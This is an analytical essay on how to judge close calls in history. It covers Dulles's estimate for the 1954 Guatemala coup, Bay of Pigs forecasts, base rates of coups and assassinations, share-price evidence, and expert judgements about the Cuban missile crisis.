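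Historians can follow the CIA's opinion of the operation almost daily in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1952-1954*, a volume of documents on the coup. On 19 June an officer in Guatemala wrote that the operation was certain to succeed if the army's high command changed sides and would fail if the high command backed Árbenz. The next day the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, sent the president an assessment drafted by his subordinate Richard Bissell, *Memorandum by the Director of Central Intelligence (Dulles) to the President* (Dulles, 1954). Dulles called the outcome "very much in doubt" and expected the effort to weaken after about 24 hours unless other opponents of Árbenz rose. Early on 21 June the operation's headquarters in Florida asked for more freedom to use its aircraft and warned that a refusal would probably mean "total defeat in about 48 hours". That night Dulles cabled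 the American ambassador, John Peurifoy, that the rebels "may well be crushed" unless much of the army joined them.

By then the rebels were also running out of aircraft. Eisenhower agreed to replace two they had lost, and on 24 June the CIA authorised the first bombing of military targets in Guatemala City.

Árbenz had sent most of the capital's troops by rail to Zacapa, near the front, to destroy the rebels. Their officers did not fear Castillo Armas, but they feared that the United States would send in the Marines if they beat him. On 23 June an official of Guatemala's Communist party visited Zacapa and found the officers unwilling to fight. Árbenz sent an officer he trusted to check. The officer returned on 25 June with the same news and a warning that the army would depose Árbenz if he did not resign. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2004), Árbenz then ordered the army to arm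 peasants and trade unionists, and so lost the officers' remaining loyalty. He resigned on 27 June.

The CIA knew almost nothing about this. On the evening of 26 June its station in Guatemala City reported that Árbenz was apparently planning to hold out at least until his army was defeated. The next afternoon the station reported that his government was about to surrender.

When Árbenz resigned, power passed to the army chief, Colonel Carlos Enrique Díaz, rather than to Castillo Armas. Díaz avoided negotiating with Castillo Armas, and on 28 June the CIA station complained that "we have been double-crossed". Early the next morning another colonel, Elfego Monzón, overthrew Díaz and agreed to talks, and Castillo Armas eventually became head of the junta.

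### "About 20 per cent"

The odds come from Eisenhower's memoir, *Mandate for Change* (1963). By his account, the meeting took place on the afternoon of 22 June. Henry Holland, the State Department's senior official for Latin America, opposed replacing the aircraft because other Latin American republics would see it as intervention. Eisenhower asked Dulles what Castillo Armas's chances would be without the aircraft, and Dulles answered, "About zero." With them, he said, "About 20 per cent." As the meeting broke up, Eisenhower told Dulles that the figure had persuaded him because it was realistic, and that an estimate of 90 percent would have made the decision much harder.

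A counterfactual in which Eisenhower refuses the aircraft would satisfy Ferguson's rule about recorded options, since his advisers disagreed and Holland argued for refusal. The man running the operation also estimated the consequence of refusal, while neither Hindenburg's advisers nor Cortés's captains left a comparable estimate.

However, Eisenhower published the conversation nine years later, and other parts of his account are unreliable. He describes rebel planes bombing an ordnance depot before the meeting, although the CIA had not yet authorised any bombing in the capital. The UMBC Center for History Education's *Eisenhower Memoirs, 1963* notes that he never acknowledged the CIA's role in the coup. In the memoir, the bombers are "presumably" under Castillo Armas's direction, and Dulles seems to be commenting on a rebellion he had no part in, although his agency was choosing the targets.

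The cables from those days contain no percentages, but their pessimism fits the memoir. "About zero" is close to the Florida headquarters' prediction of total defeat. On 24 June, two days after the meeting, Bissell wrote that Washington was unlikely to decide whether to recognise a rebel government until the rebels had "at least an even chance" of winning, which he evidently thought they did not yet have. Eisenhower's joke about 90 percent also makes sense only if Dulles had given a low figure. The joke may have helped fix that figure in memory, but years of retelling may also have made the figure more dramatic.

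Theodore Sorensen, an aide to President John F. Kennedy, gave a rival account in 1965. He wrote that Dulles told Kennedy he had been certain of success in Guatemala and had said so to Eisenhower. *The "Confessions" of Allen Dulles* (Vandenbroucke, 1984) cites a note of a telephone call that August in which Dulles told Eisenhower that Sorensen had completely misrepresented their talk. This counts against Sorensen's version but does not confirm the 20 percent. Both accounts could also be accurate if Dulles was confident before the invasion and gloomy four days into it.

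Dulles probably gave a low estimate of the chance of success with the aircraft and a much lower one without them. The exact figure of 20 percent is less certain, and any figure from 10 to 35 percent would be consistent with the evidence.

Even an accurate quotation might not reflect what Dulles believed. He wanted the aircraft, so he had a reason to make the prospects without them sound hopeless. He also had a reason not to promise too much with them, because a modest forecast would protect him if the rebels lost. An advocate's recorded forecast is still useful, but a forecast from someone with nothing to gain from the answer is better evidence.

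Eisenhower's question about Castillo Armas's chances was also vague about the outcome, because Árbenz could fall without Castillo Armas taking power. Dulles had cabled the night before that if the army moved against Árbenz, "it, not Calligeris, will rule the country" (Calligeris was the CIA's code name for Castillo Armas). If, for example, Dulles gave Castillo Armas a 20 percent chance of taking power and the army a further 15 percent chance of removing Árbenz and keeping power for itself, Árbenz's chance of falling would have been 35 percent. A historian who quoted 20 percent as the chance that Árbenz would fall would make the coup look harder than Dulles thought it was.

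Dulles did not know what the officers at Zacapa were thinking, which was the most important fact. On 23 June, one of those officers could reasonably have put the chance of Árbenz falling well above one half. Dulles's estimate may have been reasonable given his evidence, but the coup's prospects were better than they looked from Washington.

Nobody can check Dulles's estimate that the chance of success without the aircraft was "about zero", because Eisenhower sent them. The army's behaviour suggests that the estimate was too low. Eisenhower himself attributed the victory mainly to the disaffection of the armed forces, and thought that the air support gave them an excuse to act. The officers' fear of the Marines did not depend on two more fighters. But a rebel collapse on 24 June might have persuaded them that Washington was not serious. The aircraft may therefore have raised the chance of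 success from 30 percent to 50, say, instead of from zero to 20. Dulles would then have been right about how much the aircraft mattered, but would have underestimated the chance of success both with and without them.

### The Bay of Pigs estimate

In April 1961 the CIA tried a similar operation against Fidel Castro in Cuba. Dulles was still director, and Bissell was in charge of the plan. The Kennedy School of Government's *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* puts the landing force at about 1,400 Cuban exiles. Castro's forces killed or captured almost all of them within days.

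This time, a forecast written before the event survives. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success" in an evaluation reproduced in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*. They added that success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, and that their view of the exiles' fighting ability came from second- and third-hand reports. General David Gray, who led the evaluation, later said that "fair chance" had meant about 30 percent.

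There is no known written record of the number Eisenhower remembered. In Gray's case, the phrase was written at the time, but he put a number on it only after a disaster, when hindsight bias would have encouraged him to remember more doubt than he had felt. He may well have been right, but readers in the White House had only the phrase, and they could have taken "fair" to mean 50 percent or more.

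Other forecasts were just as vague. The A-Mark Foundation quotes Bissell as arguing in 1961 that the exile force had "a good chance" of overthrowing Castro or at least of starting a damaging civil war. Since a civil war would be much easier to achieve, his forecast gives little indication of how likely an overthrow was. In an article he drafted in 1965 but never published, Dulles maintained that the planners had promised Kennedy a "good fighting chance, and no more". He was defending himself against the charge that he had misled the president.

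The plan also changed after the Joint Chiefs evaluated it. They had considered a landing near the town of Trinidad, close to mountains where the survivors could have fought on as guerrillas. The landing was then moved to the Bay of Pigs, separated from those mountains by about eighty miles of often impassable swamp. Kennedy later called off an air strike planned for the morning of the landing. The Joint Chiefs' estimate of 30 percent, if that is what they meant, was therefore for the Trinidad plan, which was never carried out.

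Dulles wrote in his private notes that the planners did not challenge Kennedy's insistence on a quiet landing at the Bay of Pigs without American combat forces, because they expected him to authorise whatever success required once the crisis came. Vandenbroucke thinks they had learned to expect this partly from Guatemala, where Eisenhower had sent aircraft when the rebels were close to collapse. In a published reply, Bissell denied that the planners had hidden the plan's weaknesses, but admitted that they had no proper fallback if the beachhead failed.

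An expected rescue can make a large difference to a forecast. Suppose the landing had a 60 percent chance of success with full American support and a 10 percent chance without it. A planner who was 90 percent sure of that support would give the operation

0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.55,

or a 55 percent chance. Kennedy, if he had already decided to refuse, should have given it 10 percent. The two men could agree on every military detail and still be 45 points apart, and neither would see why unless the planner stated his assumption.

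### One success and one failure

If the figures are right, Dulles gave the Guatemala coup a 20 percent chance and it succeeded, while the Joint Chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a 30 percent chance and it failed. These two outcomes don't show that Dulles was wrong and the Joint Chiefs were right. A forecast of 20 percent allows for success one time in five, and the failure at the Bay of Pigs would also have been consistent with a forecast of 60 percent.

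The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Dulles's score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and the Joint Chiefs' is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. The average is 0.365, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 percent.

That average is weak evidence of bad judgement. If both probabilities were exactly right and the two outcomes were independent, the actual result, a success followed by a failure, would still have had a 14 percent chance (0.2 × 0.7). Two successes, which would score even worse, would have had a 6 percent chance. Forecasters with perfectly accurate probabilities would therefore score this badly or worse one time in five. A rival who gave each operation a 60 percent chance of success would have given the actual result a 24 percent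 chance (0.6 × 0.4). The result therefore favours the rival over the official forecasters by a ratio of only 24 to 14, which should hardly change the view of anyone who had good reasons to trust either side.

Fifty forecasts of 20 percent would allow a useful test. If the forecasts were good, about ten successes would be expected, and if the outcomes were also independent, twenty or more would occur only about once in a thousand such sets. No such set exists for Dulles. Averaging his forecast with the Joint Chiefs' is also questionable, since they were different people and he spoke during an invasion, while they were evaluating a plan on paper. Coup success rates, which cover many attempts, are a better check on whether 20 percent was a sensible starting point.

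These two forecasts may also be famous because of what followed. People retell Eisenhower's story because the coup succeeded despite long odds, and Gray's because a vague phrase preceded a disaster. If an adviser gave a minor coup a 20 percent chance and it failed, nobody had much reason to put the conversation in a memoir. A collection of remembered forecasts would therefore contain too many surprises and make the forecasters look worse than they were.

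Dulles's forecast is more useful as evidence about the coup than as a test of his judgment. It supports the claim that failure looked probable to a well-placed observer on 22 June, which the rebels' narrow escapes alone could not show. It does not show that failure was probable given the evidence available inside the Guatemalan army.

### Share prices as a second record

Investors with money at stake also had opinions about coups. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011) studied those opinions through the share prices of companies that had lost property to governments the CIA later tried to overthrow. These companies stood to gain if a new government returned the property. The economists took the dates of top-secret coup authorisations from declassified CIA documents and examined daily share prices around those dates. *Looking for Fingerprints Left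 in the Data*, a Knowledge Problem blog post on an early draft, lists the coups as Guatemala, Chile, Cuba and Iran.

This design is an event study. For each day, researchers estimate the return a share would normally have earned given how the whole market moved, and subtract it from the actual return. If a share that usually moves in line with the market rises 3 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, its abnormal return is 2 percent. The sum of these differences over several days is the cumulative abnormal return. Because the sample contained few events, Dube and colleagues also devised two statistical tests that do not require a large sample.

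Dube, Kaplan and Naidu estimate that the authorisation of a coup raised the share price of a fully nationalised company by 9 percent over four days and by more than 13 percent over sixteen. Most of the companies had lost only part of their property, so these estimates are scaled up to full nationalisation. The unscaled average returns in their 2009 draft were 1.5 percent over four days and more than 3 percent over thirteen. Authorisations accounted for more of the rise in prices than the coups did. The public could not have known about the authorisations, so the most likely explanation is that people with secret information traded on it or passed it on.

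The Cuban operations had no such effect, which Dube and colleagues attribute to wide publicity and poor execution. Investors may have priced in the publicised plans long before the formal authorisation, or they may have thought the plans were so bad that authorising them hardly improved the chance of overthrowing Castro. Only the second explanation would mean that investors expected the Bay of Pigs to fail.

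To turn a price into a probability, a historian has to know what the company would be worth in each outcome. If investors care only about average gains, the price *P* is

*P* = *p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F*,

where *p* is the probability of a successful coup, *S* is the company's value if one succeeds, and *F* is its value otherwise. Rearranged, this gives *p* = (*P* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

Suppose a fully nationalised company's shares trade at $100, and would be worth $160 after a successful coup and $85 without one. The implied probability of a successful coup is 15/75, or 20 percent. If secret news then raises the price by 9 percent, to $109, the probability becomes 24/75, or 32 percent. But if a successful coup would make the shares worth only $130, the same prices imply a rise from 33 to 53 percent. Nobody observes both values, because only one outcome happens, and the price after a successful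 coup also reflects anything else investors have learned by then.

The calculation also assumes that nothing else affected the company that week and that the share price fully reflected the secret information. The price rose more over sixteen days, which suggests that the information spread slowly, so the four-day change may understate what the insiders believed.

An authorisation also changes the chance that a coup will be attempted, which is different from the chance that an attempt will succeed. In the first example, investors might have believed throughout that an attempt had a 50 percent chance of success. If the authorisation raised the chance of an attempt from 40 to 64 percent, the overall probability of a successful coup would rise from 20 to 32 percent, as before. The price would rise even though investors thought an attempt no more likely to succeed.

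Share prices just before and just after a coup come closer to measuring how near it was to failing. If a share rises from its value with no prospect of a coup to its value after a successful one, the fraction of the rise that occurs before the result is known equals the probability investors gave to success at that point. More of the rise followed the authorisations than the coups, so investors may on average have thought success more likely than not by the time of the launch. This inference is loose because it combines several countries and assumes that investors did not expect a coup at first and were certain of its success by the end.

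A historian could check whether United Fruit's share price changed after the meeting of 22 June. Suppose that the expropriated land was worth 10 percent of the company, that a successful coup would return all of it, and that the price had previously allowed for no chance of this. If news of the aircraft leaked and investors agreed with Dulles that the chance of success had risen from zero to 20 percent, the share price should have risen by about 2 percent, which could be hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement. Even a clear rise might not be independent evidence, because the buyers could have got their information from somebody close to Dulles, and the price would then reflect his opinion.

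## Success rates of assassination and coup attempts

Dulles's estimate of 20 percent for Castillo Armas would be easier to judge if we knew how often similar attempts succeed. Counting many attempts provides a starting point that does not depend on anyone's memory of a meeting, and it partly meets Dawes's demand for statistical evidence behind counterfactuals. But the count has to cover failures as thoroughly as successes, and the attempts in it have to resemble the one being judged.

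### Attempts on the lives of national leaders

In many accounts of near-failure, somebody almost killed the leader. The economists Jones and Olken studied assassination attempts in *Hit or Miss?* (2009) to learn whether assassinations change a country's institutions and wars. They compared successful assassinations with failed attempts because assassins tend to strike in troubled times, which would make a comparison with countries at peace misleading.

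Jones and Olken searched newspaper archives for attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004 and found 298, of which 59 killed the leader. They classify 251 of the attempts as serious, meaning the attacker used the weapon, for example by firing a gun or setting off a bomb. About 24 percent of serious attempts succeeded. Guns killed the leader roughly three times in ten, and bombs less than one time in ten.

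Jones and Olken assume that small accidents largely decide whether a leader dies once an attack is under way, not that attacks themselves happen at random. For example, on 8 November 1939 Georg Elser's bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes after Hitler had left. Hitler had cut his speech short to catch a train because fog, which had nothing to do with the strength of his regime, threatened to keep him from flying back to Berlin.

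If the assumption is right, countries whose leaders died should have been similar, before the attacks, to countries whose leaders survived. Jones and Olken compared the two groups on factors such as democracy, war, economic development and the leader's time in office, and found them broadly similar. The type of weapon did predict success, so they adjusted for it. These tests cannot rule out unmeasured differences. For example, a dictator with excellent bodyguards would be more likely to survive an attack, and he might also run a regime that is harder to change.

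Jones and Olken found that a move to democracy was about 13 percentage points more likely after the assassination of an autocrat than after a failed attempt on one. They conclude that "small sources of randomness can have a pronounced effect on history". Nobody can observe what would have happened in Germany if the 1939 bomb had killed Hitler, but across 251 attacks, the cases where the leader survived show roughly what would have happened in the other cases if those leaders had survived too. Most autocracies did not become democracies when the autocrat died, which limits what a near miss can prove.

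### What "almost killed" is worth

Suppose a usurper would have had a 60 percent chance of taking power if nobody had attacked him, and an assassin then fired at him. At the average rate for serious attempts, he had a 76 percent chance of surviving. If his death would have ended the whole enterprise, his chance of success when the attack began was

0.76 × 0.60 ≈ 0.46,

or 46 percent. If a deputy could have carried on with a 30 percent chance, the movement's chance was 0.76 × 0.60 + 0.24 × 0.30, or about 53 percent. One attack therefore takes 14 points off the usurper's own chance of success, but only 7 points off the chance that his movement wins. A bomb would usually take off less than a gun.

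The reduction is much smaller at an earlier date. If the usurper had a 10 percent chance, when he set out, of facing a serious attack during his campaign, his chance of dying in one was only about 2.4 percent.

The average success rate covers shots that missed as well as shots that wounded the leader, so a historian who knows the details of an attempt can adjust the rate to fit it. Knowing how narrowly the attempt failed is not enough to do this. For example, Hitler left a meeting thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded there in 1939, but to judge how much danger he had been in, one would also want to know how often he left such meetings early.

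The leaders in this count were also in office, usually with guards, whereas many anecdotes concern men who had not yet taken power. The four Aztecs dragging Cortés away in 1521 were much more likely to kill him than a gunman in a crowd is to kill a leader. Hitler's collision with a lorry would need a base rate from road accidents, because it was not an attack.

### Counting coups

The best-known count of coup attempts is by the political scientists Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of 1991 sidelined Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, so their coup counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne admit that the one-week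 threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it lets them classify attempts without guessing what the plotters wanted.

"Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010" draws on 14 earlier lists and individually checks 1,259 alleged coups, rejecting about 810. Of those rejected, 171 had no evidence that the event had happened, 167 involved no open attempt and were mostly plots or rumours, and 153 were fighting by rebels outside the state. Of the 457 attempts on the final list, 227 succeeded, or 49.7 percent. The success rate was 51.5 percent in Africa and 48.3 percent in the Americas. It has varied more over time than between these two regions, and 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded.

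The *Coup d'État Project*, from the University of Illinois's Cline Center, has a longer list because it includes conspiracies that the authorities stopped before an attempt began. Its February 2026 version contains 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. A third dataset, Colpus, was introduced in *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) and separates coups that replace a whole regime from those that only change its leader. John Chin gave its latest totals as 601 attempts and 299 successes in an October 2025 article reprinted by Telangana Today. As of December 2025, allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* reported 11 successful coups and 5 failed attempts in Africa since 2020.

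| Count | Period | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 50% |
| Colpus, from Telangana Today | 1946–2025 | 601 | 299 | 50% |
| Cline Center, launched coups only | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |
| Cline Center, with conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 472 | 41% |
| Africa, from allAfrica | 2020–2025 | 16 | 11 | 69% |

For launched coups, one half is a reasonable starting point. The researchers borrow from one another's lists, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent lists would be. The higher African figure is based on only 16 attempts, and one more failure would lower it to 65 percent. One occurred on 29 August 2026, when soldiers in Niger attacked the presidential palace. Powell and Thyne added the attempt to their online data the same day and warned that larger updates would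 soon bring "substantial revisions".

The success rate also depends on whether "attempts" means all attempts or only failed ones. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) cites Powell and Thyne's data for 112 coup attempts and 111 successful coups in Africa since 1950. If the 112 included the successes, almost every attempt would have succeeded. The figure probably covers only failed attempts, which again gives a success rate of about half.

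### Why early signals matter so much

About half of coup attempts succeed, but that does not make their outcomes random. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) is the main attempt to explain why some succeed and others fail. Orbach explains in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) that Singh sees a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer tries to join the side he expects the others to join. Singh rejects two common views, that a coup is a battle won by the stronger or more competent side and that it is a kind of election in which officers vote for the side they prefer. Officers he interviewed in Ghana said that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, and that they wanted to be on the winning side and to keep their soldiers out of a pointless fight.

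In a simple model, each commander values being on the winning side at 3 if he prefers that side and at 2 if he does not, and values being on the losing side at 0. Let *p* be his estimate of the probability that the coup will win. A commander who prefers the president expects 2*p* from joining the coup and 3(1 − *p*) from staying loyal, so he joins if *p* is above 60 percent. One who prefers the colonel joins if *p* is above 40 percent.

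If every commander gives the coup a 35 percent chance of success, they all back the president, including those who want the colonel to win. If a radio broadcast raises their estimate to 65 percent, even commanders who despise the colonel back him. Their decisions settle the outcome, so the side they expect to win does win. Little about the army differs between the two cases except what the officers expect one another to do.

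This is why plotters try to seize the broadcasting station, and why Singh thinks they should use it to announce that they have already won instead of explaining their grievances. Senior generals have an advantage because other officers more readily believe that the army will follow them. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and cancelled the attack on the parliament.

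The Turkish plotters of 2016 took over a television station and had a newscaster read an unsigned statement. Singh says in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that this lacked credibility because nobody knew who was behind the coup. Meanwhile, President Erdoğan was speaking to the country on CNN Türk, which the plotters had not yet shut down. In Niger, state television went off the air for just over an hour, according to Ehigiator (2026) in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*. The defence minister then used it to describe the attack and the security forces' response, so officers waiting to see who was winning would have heard the government's version.

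Critics think Singh underrates loyalty and ideology. Orbach's best example is the plot of 20 July 1944, when German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the state. Both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive. After Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler had survived, the plotters kept assuring colleagues that the whole army was with them, but few believed it. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel officers seemed to be gaining support until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. Orbach also objects that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana.

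The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, questions the order of cause and effect. Plotters may get on the air and sound convincing because the regime has already lost its support. If so, a historian who imagines a failed coup succeeding through a better broadcast may also have to change the army's view of the government, and the counterfactual would then no longer be a minimal rewrite.

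Even with these corrections, Singh's account makes close-call counterfactuals about coups more believable. A dead telephone line can matter a great deal if the regiment's commander is trying to predict what other commanders will do and hears only from the colonel. But the account also makes near-failure less informative. If almost every successful coup includes an hour when one call or broadcast could have reversed it, finding such an hour in a particular coup does not show that it was less likely than average to succeed.

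### Combining a base rate with evidence

Evidence changes the estimate only if it is more common in failures than in successes, or the reverse. Suppose that 100 of 200 launched coups succeeded, and that the plotters failed to secure the main garrison in 20 of the successes and 60 of the failures. Of those 80 coups, 20 succeeded, so learning that the garrison was left unsecured lowers the estimated probability of success from 50 to 25 percent.

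The same calculation is quicker with odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (frequency in successes ÷ frequency in failures).

Multiplying the starting odds of 1 by the ratio of 1/3 gives odds of 1/3, or a 25 percent chance of success. The colonel would have been in this position at 3:00 a.m. on 10 June, with an armoured regiment asleep outside the city. A claim that he was likely to fail would then have a stated basis that other historians could dispute.

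They could dispute the starting point. If they started from the recent African record of 11 successes to 5 failures, the same evidence about the garrison would bring the probability of success down to 42 percent instead of 25. They could also dispute the ratio of three to one, which is invented here. With the original starting point, a ratio of two to one would give a probability of 33 percent. A researcher could estimate the ratio by checking what happened to the main garrison in a few hundred coups, but hindsight could bias the result, because someone who knows that a coup failed may be quicker to describe its hold on the garrison as insecure.

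A second fact should be compared only among coups that share the first, because the two may overlap. Suppose the president also escaped. Plotters who cannot secure a garrison are probably also worse at catching presidents, so the unsecured garrison already makes an escape more likely. If, among coups where the garrison was unsecured, the president escaped in 80 percent of those that failed and 60 percent of those that succeeded, the odds of success are 1/3 × 60/80, which is 1/4, or a probability of 20 percent. If escapes are twice as common in failures as in successes across all coups, using that ratio instead would give odds of 1/3 × 1/2, which is 1/6, or a probability of 14 percent, but it would count the overlap twice.

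Dulles's estimate of a 20 percent chance of success in Guatemala can be checked in the same way. To reach it from even odds, he would have needed evidence four times as common in failures as in successes. By 22 June the rebels had lost almost half of their regular force, so he could reasonably have judged the evidence to be that strong. It is less clear that he should have started at even odds, because an invasion by a few hundred exiles is not a typical coup. If such invasions succeed one time in four, evidence only three times as common in failures would have lowered his estimate to 10 percent.

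### What the counts leave out

Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours because newspapers often miss them and governments invent them to justify arrests. The Cline Center's rate of 41 percent is a closer guide to the chance of success at the start of planning, but it is probably still much too high because so many plots leave no trace.

Some launched attempts may be missing too, and a failure that loyal troops ended within an hour is easier to miss than a change of president. Powell and Thyne checked for this by examining the alleged coups they could not verify, and found no significant pattern by region or year. That test could detect uneven reporting, but not failures that were underreported at a similar rate across all regions and years. If one in four failed attempts is missing from their data, the true success rate would be about 43 percent.

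Plotters also choose when to act, and those who expect to lose mostly don't try. The success rate of one half therefore describes attempts by people who thought the risk worth taking. Coups launched at random times would probably succeed less often.

Researchers disagree about which events to count. In the two updates that added most of the recent entries, the Cline Center included 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 from Colpus. It has also reclassified an attempted coup in Brazil as a conspiracy. When Colonel Michael Randrianirina took power in Madagascar in 2025, the country's constitutional court declared the presidency vacant and handed it to him. The African Union suspended Madagascar for an unconstitutional change of government, but the Southern African Development Community did not, according to ISS, an African research institute.

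Most of the famous cases fall outside the definitions of a coup. Hitler's appointment was legal, and Powell and Thyne also exclude leaders who seize extra powers once in office, as Hitler did in 1933. Cortés was a foreign invader. Guatemala is a borderline case, since exiles invaded but serving officers forced Árbenz out.

A historian can compare a coup attempt with more similar cases, but each added criterion leaves fewer of them. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre 2023) records who led 474 coups between 1950 and 2020, so a historian can compare a colonel with other middle-ranking officers. Matching by region as well would leave far fewer cases. Powell and Thyne list only 12 attempts in Europe, of which 4 succeeded, and this is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 10 to 65 percent. Their list begins in 1950, so it includes no attempts from between the world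 wars.

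## Experts judge how close the Cuban missile crisis came to war

A base rate gives a historian a starting point, but someone still has to weigh the details of a case and turn them into a number. The best-documented test of how well experts do this concerns the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. As with historical seizures of power, the outcome is known, but experts disagree about how easily it could have been different.

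American spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles, while some of his advisers wanted to bomb the sites or invade. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them.

Historians know far more about this crisis than about most coups. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein searched archives in four countries and interviewed former officials for a book on Cold War crises. Former members of Kennedy's administration had long said that Khrushchev would not have sent the missiles if Kennedy had been firmer at the Bay of Pigs and in Berlin. Soviet evidence suggested instead that Khrushchev sent them secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared the American navy would stop the ships. Lebow and Stein still had no hard evidence of the motives behind some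 of the two leaders' key decisions. Since experts contradict themselves about this crisis, they are unlikely to do better with a coup whose plotters wrote nothing down.

### Who rejects a close call

*Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) reports two surveys, of 87 and 63 scholars, and three experiments. A covering law is a general rule that explains particular events, such as the rule that nuclear weapons deter rational governments from attacking each other. In the surveys, the more strongly scholars were committed to a theory, the more readily they rejected close-call counterfactuals (claims that events nearly turned out differently) that threatened it.

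Scholars can defend a theory against a close call in three ways. Suppose a critic of deterrence claims that the crisis would have become a war if Kennedy had bombed the missile sites on the first day. A supporter can reject the antecedent by arguing that Kennedy was too cautious to do it. The supporter can also reject the connecting principle. Some of Lebow's colleagues did this when they told him that the Soviets had to give in because the United States was so much stronger in the Caribbean and in nuclear weapons. Finally, the supporter can offer a second-order counterfactual, arguing that later events would still have prevented war. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made this kind of argument during the crisis when he insisted that if Khrushchev had other ideas, more sober Soviet officials would soon take charge.

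Theory seems to affect the later steps of the argument more than the first. Lebow reported from the surveys that the scholars most attached to theories such as nuclear deterrence were the most likely to use second-order counterfactuals to argue that history would have returned to its course. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, a seminar on forecasting, said that political opponents seldom disagree about antecedents. For example, American liberals and conservatives agree that an assassin almost killed Ronald Reagan in 1981, but disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have survived into the 1990s if Reagan had never been president. When Tetlock asked experts that second question, their answers followed their politics so closely that it could have been an item in a test of ideology.

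Experts can have good reason to reject close calls that threaten their theories. Anyone with good evidence that deterrence works should think that war was unlikely in 1962, and should doubt that a small change would have caused one. An earlier finding is harder to explain this way. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defense*, Tetlock (1998) found that experts rejected close calls that undermined their explanations of the past but welcomed close calls that excused their failed forecasts. For example, someone who had predicted that Communist hardliners would regain control in Moscow could point out that they almost did in August 1991.

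Both tendencies were stronger among experts with a high **need for closure**, a preference for firm, simple explanations over open questions. Lebow later described such people as hostile to contingency except when it helps them explain away an outcome that does not fit their views. If the same is true of historians who study coups, their judgements of how close a coup came to failing partly reflect their general theories of how regimes fall. A historian who believes that unpopular governments are doomed has a reason to deny that the colonel nearly lost. If the colonel had lost, the same historian would have a reason to say that the colonel nearly won.

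### Two curves that should be mirror images

In the first experiment, Tetlock and Lebow asked 76 experts when some form of peaceful resolution became inevitable and when all alternative, more violent endings became impossible. The experts then estimated how likely each outcome had been on the earlier days of the crisis.

Plotting the answers gives two curves. The **inevitability curve** shows the probability of peace, which reaches 1 on the day the expert thinks peace became certain. The **impossibility curve** shows the probability of any more violent ending, which falls to 0 on the day the expert thinks violence could no longer happen. The inevitability curve is like the success probability at a date, but it is plotted over a series of dates and measures the chance of a peaceful ending.

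The crisis was going to end either peacefully or more violently, so on any given day the probabilities of the two outcomes should add up to 1. But when Tetlock and Lebow compared experts who had judged peace first with experts who had judged violence first, the sum was 1.19. The figures below are invented to illustrate such a result, and their sums before the last day average 1.19.

| Date in 1962 | Peaceful ending | More violent ending | Sum |
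|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| 22 October | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1.20 |
| 27 October | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 29 October | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first group's answers imply a 35 percent chance of violence on 22 October, while the second group's imply 55 percent. Neither group made an arithmetical mistake, and the contradiction appears only when someone compares their answers. It probably arises because each question leads people to look for reasons why the outcome it names would happen.

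"More violent" is also a broader category than nuclear war. It includes a clash between two ships that kills a few sailors, an invasion of Cuba, and an exchange of missiles. An expert who put the chance of a more violent ending at 50 percent could still put the chance of nuclear war at 2 percent.

### Unpacking the violent endings

The second experiment, with 64 experts, tested what happens when people think about violent endings in detail. They can divide "a more violent ending" by the location of the fighting, the number of deaths and the weapons used, or they can list the moments at which the crisis could have escalated. Tetlock mentions a collision between a Soviet submarine and an American destroyer as an event that experts might consider.

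Unpacking raised the sum of the two probabilities to 1.38 among experts with a low need for closure. It had less effect on experts with a high need for closure. Unpacking also reduced the correlation between the experts' theories and their judgements of the crisis from 0.61 to 0.27. Theoretical commitment therefore accounted for about 37 percent of the variation in judgements without unpacking and about 7 percent with it (the squares of the correlations).

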